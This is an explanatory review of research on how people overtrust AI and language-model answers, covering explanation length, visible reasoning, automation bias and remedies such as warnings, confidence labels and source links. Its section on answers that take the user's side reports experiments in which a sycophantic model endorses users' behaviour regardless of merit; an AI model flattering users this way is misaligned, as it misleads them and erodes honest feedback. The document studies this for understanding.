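A model's token probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information users get from the text. The researchers showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

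People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's estimates were further from the models' real accuracy than the models' probabilities were. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models. The size of that gap is less informative, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the selected multiple-choice questions right, so someone with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, which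 depends on how people ranked the answers rather than on how high their estimates were.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

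People who can explain something in detail often know it well. A detailed explanation is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a language model, which can generate one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. The models in this study are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the result is mostly about how people read answers.

### Visible reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

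Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The third column, the share of wrong answers accepted, is calculated from the other results.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 75% | 58% | 58% |
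| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text judged answers slightly better than people who saw nothing. The text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. These results support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of 2 or even 5 points. The full text also did no better overall than arguments on both sides, the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample.

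None of these formats helped much. The best groups judged correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Checking a derivation line by line works only if the reader knows enough to recognize a bad step.

Explanations had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment that Palod and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

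### Advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. The following experiments used scripted or simulated advice instead of a language model, so they can show how people respond to the idea of an AI adviser, but not how they respond to a chatbot's fluent writing.

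In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

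In a laboratory experiment, 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In an online version with 423 people, they did so 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference online. Participants still changed their minds 65.1% of the time when a plain machine only displayed its verdict as text.

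The people who gave way had been less sure at the start. In the laboratory, they rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 among those who stood firm. The task does not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues stress, so the results don't show how often trained operators would defer.

Evidence for a bias specific to machines is weaker. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction labeled as coming from an AI system or from people. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of 80 predictions when they were labeled as AI and 46.9 when they were labeled as human, a difference that was not statistically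 significant.

They were also somewhat selective in using the predictions. In the AI group, people agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 45% of the wrong ones. They would have made some of those errors without the AI, since people in an earlier study who saw no predictions misjudged about a third of the faces.

Attitudes toward AI mattered more than the label. Pearson and colleagues found that people in the AI group with fewer negative feelings about AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but they found no such link in the human group. This resembles Shaw and Nave's result about trust in AI. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites research in which attitudes toward AI predicted error detection better than demographics did. None of these comparisons can show that attitudes caused the errors.

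Expertise only partly protects people from trusting wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

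People don't defer to machines on everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often questioned whether a robot could give moral advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly, though people may not recognize or admit doing so.

### Answers that take the user's side

Agreement can raise confidence even when it contains no information. Holbrook's robot agreed at random, yet people who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on the 100-point scale. A sycophantic language model creates a similar problem because it often agrees whether or not the user is right.

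*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Of these, 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a language model for eight rounds. The model was set either to endorse their behavior or to disapprove of it. The other participants imagined being in a conflict and read a prepared reply. The conflict was adapted from a post on a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

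People who received sycophantic replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the reading experiments, they also trusted the model's competence 6 to 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The same replies made them more convinced that they were right (25% more in the live chats) and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some participants described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

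Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a piece of advice came from a person and others that the same advice came from AI. The AI group trusted the advice less, but it changed their judgment about as much as it changed the other group's.

The experiments always compared a flattering model with one that disapproved, so part of the difference in trust may come from dislike of criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. Still, they show that people can come to trust a model more for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

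### Errors that nobody notices

People learn how far to trust a source partly from the mistakes they catch. If a model is wrong in a share e of its answers and the user notices a share d of those errors, the error rate that the user experiences is

e × d

Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong and its user notices a fifth of the errors, so it seems to be wrong 2% of the time. A new version gets 5% wrong, but its errors are subtler and the user notices only a tenth of them, so the apparent error rate falls to 0.5%. The real error rate has halved, but the apparent rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and the user may reduce their checking by too much. Users are also most likely to notice errors in subjects they know well, where they need the model least.

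The experiments fit this account. Nobody told Holbrook's participants or those in Shaw and Nave's first experiment whether their answers were right, and bad advice continued to influence them. People rejected wrong answers about twice as often in the experiment that included feedback, although the pay may explain some of the difference.

People also misjudge their own reliance. In the study by Pearson and colleagues, participants who said they had always used the predictions agreed with an average of only 49.7 of the 80, compared with 43.5 for those who said they had not used them.

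### When following the model is sensible

If a model is usually more accurate than its user, following it raises the user's average accuracy, even though the user also adopts some of its errors. People who often follow a model are therefore not necessarily irrational, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

The case for deferring is strongest when the two disagree. For a question with two possible answers, let m be the model's accuracy and u the user's. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is the one who is right in a disagreement is

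m(1 − u) / [m(1 − u) + u(1 − m)]

Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 90% of the time. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is right is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%, so the user should normally defer to it. If the model is right only half the time, that chance drops to 30%, and the user should not defer.

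Most of these experiments put people in the second situation without telling them. Participants who knew AI systems to be fairly reliable had some reason to defer, but were counted as overtrusting when they did. The table compares accuracy with and without advice that was right about half the time. The averages for Shaw and Nave's first experiment and for Holbrook's experiments are calculated from the published results.

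| Experiment | Language model? | Accuracy without advice | Average accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Yes | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Shaw and Nave, unlimited time | Yes | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Shaw and Nave, 30 seconds per problem | Yes | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Shaw and Nave, no pay or feedback | Yes | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Shaw and Nave, pay and feedback | Yes | 64.2% | 63.3% |
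| Pearson and colleagues, AI label | No | about 67% | 66% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | No | 72.1% | about 63% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | No | 65.0% | about 53% |

In four of the five comparisons from Shaw and Nave, people were more accurate on average with a model that was wrong half the time than with no model. Those who scored below 50% on their own would have gained even by copying every answer. If people in the first experiment had kept using the model in the same way, a model that was right only about 36% of the time would have left them no worse off. The people who received pay and feedback scored 64.2% alone, so they had more to lose by copying, and they rejected more wrong answers.

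These experiments are nevertheless good evidence of overreliance, because the problems were easy to check. In the bat and ball problem, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10. Participants who had a financial incentive to be accurate and regularly saw evidence that the model made mistakes still followed 58% of its wrong answers when they consulted it. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, but they could have caught many of them with a few seconds of arithmetic.

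Deferring to the model was closer to sensible on the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Deferring even more often would have slightly improved their scores, but they lacked a way to tell which answers were doubtful.

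Holbrook's participants lost accuracy by deferring, but they had little chance of discovering that the robot was useless. If their errors were independent, a person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about 4 of the 12 images. The random robot disagreed with participants on about 6. Without feedback, few people could tell from 12 images which kind of robot they had.

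The mammography experiment shows that people can rely on advice too much and too little at once. Inexperienced radiologists adopted most of the system's errors and also rejected some of its correct suggestions. The system was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so accepting every suggestion would have given them 70% accuracy. They averaged about 62%, if their accuracy with correct suggestions applies to those 28.

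Palod and colleagues explain why researchers plant so many errors. If the AI were nearly perfect, people who accepted every answer would almost always be right, and researchers could not tell whether those people were evaluating the answers. Planted errors therefore help measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, but the resulting rates are weak evidence of how often a model that is right 95% of the time misleads people.

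High average accuracy also doesn't justify deferring to a model on every kind of question. Suppose a model answers 97% of general questions correctly but only 60% of questions about a town's building rules, while a local builder answers 75% of the building questions correctly. The builder gains by following the model on general questions but loses 15 percentage points of accuracy by following it on the building rules. The model's fluent answers about those rules look much like its other answers, so the builder has to know where the model tends to be weak.

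## What warnings, confidence labels and training change

A warning can make people reject more of a model's answers without helping them tell which ones are wrong. Anyone judging a remedy for overreliance therefore has to count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones. Pay and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but ordinary users rarely get either. Most proposed remedies instead change what people see next to an answer or learn beforehand.

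### Counting the right answers that people lose

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and users accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers these rates to 80% and 70%, users avoid one wrong answer but lose 13.5 right ones. The warning is then worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 13.5 times as much harm as losing a right one, which may be true of drug doses but probably not of recipes. If users look up the answers they reject, they lose time instead of right answers, making 14.5 extra checks to catch one more error.

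Now suppose that a different remedy marks doubtful answers, and that users accept 40% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones:

| Illustrative remedy | Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | Right answers accepted, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 85.5 |
| General warning | 7 | 72 |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 4 | 83.7 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 15 percentage points with no remedy, 10 with the general warning and 53 with the marks. The warning makes users more cautious but slightly worse at telling the answers apart.

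A warning's usefulness also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, the same warning would avoid 5 wrong answers per 100 and lose 7.5 right ones, which looks like a much better trade-off. Many experiments on reliance use such a mix, so they can make caution look more useful than it would be with a model that is usually right.

Acceptance rates also don't show why a remedy failed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that organizations offer in their own name, such as customer service assistants. It separates skepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined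 skepticism. When a warning has no effect, a study that measures only reliance often can't show whether people ignored the warning, checked the answer and missed the error, or never had time to check.

Remedies also differ in how closely they point to an error:

| Remedy | What it gives the user | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | General awareness | Controlled experiments |
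| Warning about a weak task | A kind of answer to check | Experiment with students under time limits |
| Uncertain wording or a confidence label | A doubtful answer, if the signal is accurate | Controlled experiments |
| Highlighting | A doubtful passage, if the signal is accurate | Controlled experiments and a field experiment |
| Links to sources | A quicker check, but no sign of which claim is wrong | Controlled experiments |
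| Answering first | Disagreements to check | Controlled experiments |
| Lesson in AI use | General awareness, and sometimes a kind of answer to check | A classroom course and a controlled experiment |

### General disclaimers

A general disclaimer mostly repeats what people have already heard. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness that generative AI makes mistakes. Many respondents also said they checked its output, for example against other online sources.

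Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment they cite, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A disclaimer may also do little to protect the organization that posts it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

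The review also cites an experiment in which a warning lowered trust in AI without reducing the influence of the AI's text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had US adults read a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics. This is the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on the subject and their general trust in AI-generated information.

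Before reading the article, some of the 603 participants in the first experiment read a 174-word warning that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent information. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no warning. ChatGPT's own notice, placed after the article, had no significant effect on trust or agreement. The article was about equally persuasive when the byline named a human author.

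The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. A longer warning again lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence, but a correction shown afterwards did reduce it. The 77-word correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized the main criticisms. Only people who received both the warning and the correction were statistically indistinguishable from a group that had never read the misleading claims.

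Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers were more skeptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied that knowledge. Chatbot users seldom get a correction, because someone has to find the error first.

The results don't show that warnings are useless. Each group had only about 100 people, and the warning's effect in the second experiment (a standardized difference of 0.25) was not reliably smaller than the correction's (0.36). And the outcome measured was agreement with a position on a disputed policy, which is different from accepting a false date or citation.

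### Warnings about a particular task

A warning may help more if it names the tasks a model does badly. Chi B. Vu and colleagues at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. According to Scientific American, the warned students were significantly more likely to check the source summaries. The warning had no significant effect on whether students checked the mathematics problems, which they seldom did.

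Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability, and some blamed the time limits. Vu concludes that "awareness alone isn't enough". The magazine doesn't give the number of students or the checking rates, so the benefit for the summaries could be large or small, and a small sample could have hidden an effect on mathematics. It also doesn't report how often ChatGPT got the problems wrong. If nearly all its answers were right, the trust some students placed in them may have fitted the actual risk better than the warning did.

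Other evidence also supports giving people specific information. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it appropriately in three domains. Such descriptions have to stay current, though. A warning about miscounted letters would now draw attention to a problem that has largely disappeared.

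### Uncertain wording and confidence labels

A model can express doubt in the answer itself. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When it began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues note that people with the AI in this experiment were still less accurate overall than people without it, even though they could also look things up elsewhere.

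Hedged wording helps users locate errors only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, the hedging is just another general disclaimer. In research reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations that matched the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested labels that a product could add to an answer. Each of 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that advised watering a snake plant every day. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with confident or cautious wording, or nothing.

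Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence signal, the average ratings were:

| Comparison | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence signal | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| Right or wrong answer | 3.77 | 3.62 |

The confidence label affected ratings about as much as the truth of the answer did. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low labels to both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows how people react to labels in general but doesn't test a system with accurate labels. If the two effects add up, labels that were always correct would have widened the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to about 0.3, which is still small on a five-point scale.

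The labels stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is a weak argument against labels, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a label. A more serious limitation is that participants only gave ratings and never had to decide whether to act on an answer. Each label also applied to a whole answer, so it could not show which claims in it were doubtful.

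In eight interviews that preceded the experiment, people disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or matched the source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said of checking it themselves, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Highlighting doubtful passages

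Marking particular passages comes closer to locating errors. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. In another, color-coding passages by factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust.

The marks are only as accurate as the system that places them. The activation classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested on choices between two scientists were not much better than chance, so marks based on them would have missed many errors and flagged many correct answers.

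Highlighting is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on longer work tasks outside the laboratory. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a 2024 field experiment with two tasks that usually took one to two hours without AI. Highlighting only possible errors made no statistically significant difference to how long people took. A more intrusive version added 43% to the time for one task and 61% for the other. A company that highlights too much could therefore lose much of the time it hoped to save.

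### Links to sources

Links to sources can make answers quicker to check, but they don't show which claim is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident and seemed to make the model's answers more credible. People who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some still accepted wrong ones.

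The benefit depends on whether people open the links, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that they often don't. One of their interviewees admitted to skipping the check when in a rush. Interviewees preferred a short excerpt from the source next to the claim, so that they wouldn't have to search the page. If the product copies the excerpt exactly instead of having the model rewrite it, the excerpt would also help expose the most common failure in HalluHard, a real source that doesn't support the claim.

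Checking a chatbot's answers against other sources doesn't always help either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may come from the people rather than the sources. The researchers also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Some participants in their own study checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

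### Answering before the model does

If people write down their own answers before they see the model's, the answers that differ are worth checking. Suppose a user would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the model gets 95 right, and their errors are independent. On average, they would disagree on 32 questions, and checking those would catch 3.5 of the model's 5 errors. Checking 32 answers at random would catch 1.6. The method works less well when a question has a tempting wrong answer, because the user and the model may both choose it.

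"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept advice. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs on people making nutrition decisions with a simulated AI adviser. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction might therefore remove the most effective designs.

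Answering first doesn't protect people if they give way when the machine's answer is different. The participants in Holbrook's drone experiments always answered before the robot did, and still changed most of the answers that differed from the robot's. In ordinary use, answering first also takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save, and users can't do it when they have no idea of the answer.

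### Lessons in AI use

A short lesson can make people more cautious without improving their judgment. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment in which some high school seniors, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then worked on math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

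A longer lesson changed students' behavior on one task but hardly changed it on another. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high school students in a summer course in June 2025. Before the lesson, all of the students said they understood well that language models can produce inaccurate information, but few could explain why. The 2.5-hour lesson covered outdated training data, invented citations, sycophancy, web search and ways to check answers.

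Li and colleagues recorded what the students did before and after the lesson, counting both choosing a suitable tool and checking answers as safer behavior. Safer behavior became much more common when students answered questions about current events, but changed little when they had to find ten links to support one side of a debate. Effort may explain the difference, since switching to a tool with web search fixes most outdated answers at once, while students have to open and read each link separately. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating a similar exercise.

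Students can also learn to check a model's output without getting better at recognizing errors. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that 91.6% of the university students surveyed endorsed verification, but fewer said they had become better at judging whether output was accurate. In interviews, one student described recalculating figures by hand, and another went back to the original sources. A third consulted authoritative sources despite limited confidence in judging what they found.

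Some ways of checking an AI's answer are much stronger than others. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) separates students who solve a problem again themselves from those who only read through the AI's steps. It also distinguishes challenging the AI directly from asking it follow-up questions designed to expose errors. A survey that asks only whether students verify answers would group all of these students together, although a student who reads a fluent but wrong derivation may well miss the mistake.

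Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. That knowledge probably came from long use, and people who have it may differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about chatbots would have the same effect.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments took only minutes, with participants spending 8 to 10 minutes on each of Spearing's and about six and a half on Warren's. Someone who sees the same notice or label every day for a year may stop noticing it. But people who keep seeing low-confidence labels on answers that turn out to be wrong could learn to use them.

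*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), an essay by a teacher of AI courses, describes students who at first accepted AI output uncritically, grew frustrated when it failed them, and by the end trusted it for some tasks and checked it for others. These are informal observations without a comparison group. The essay proposes a randomized trial that would compare lessons built around such failures with ordinary teaching and with no lesson, then, after a delay, measure how students use AI. The delay matters because, in research on misinformation, the effects of similar lessons weaken after about 13 days unless people get a reminder.
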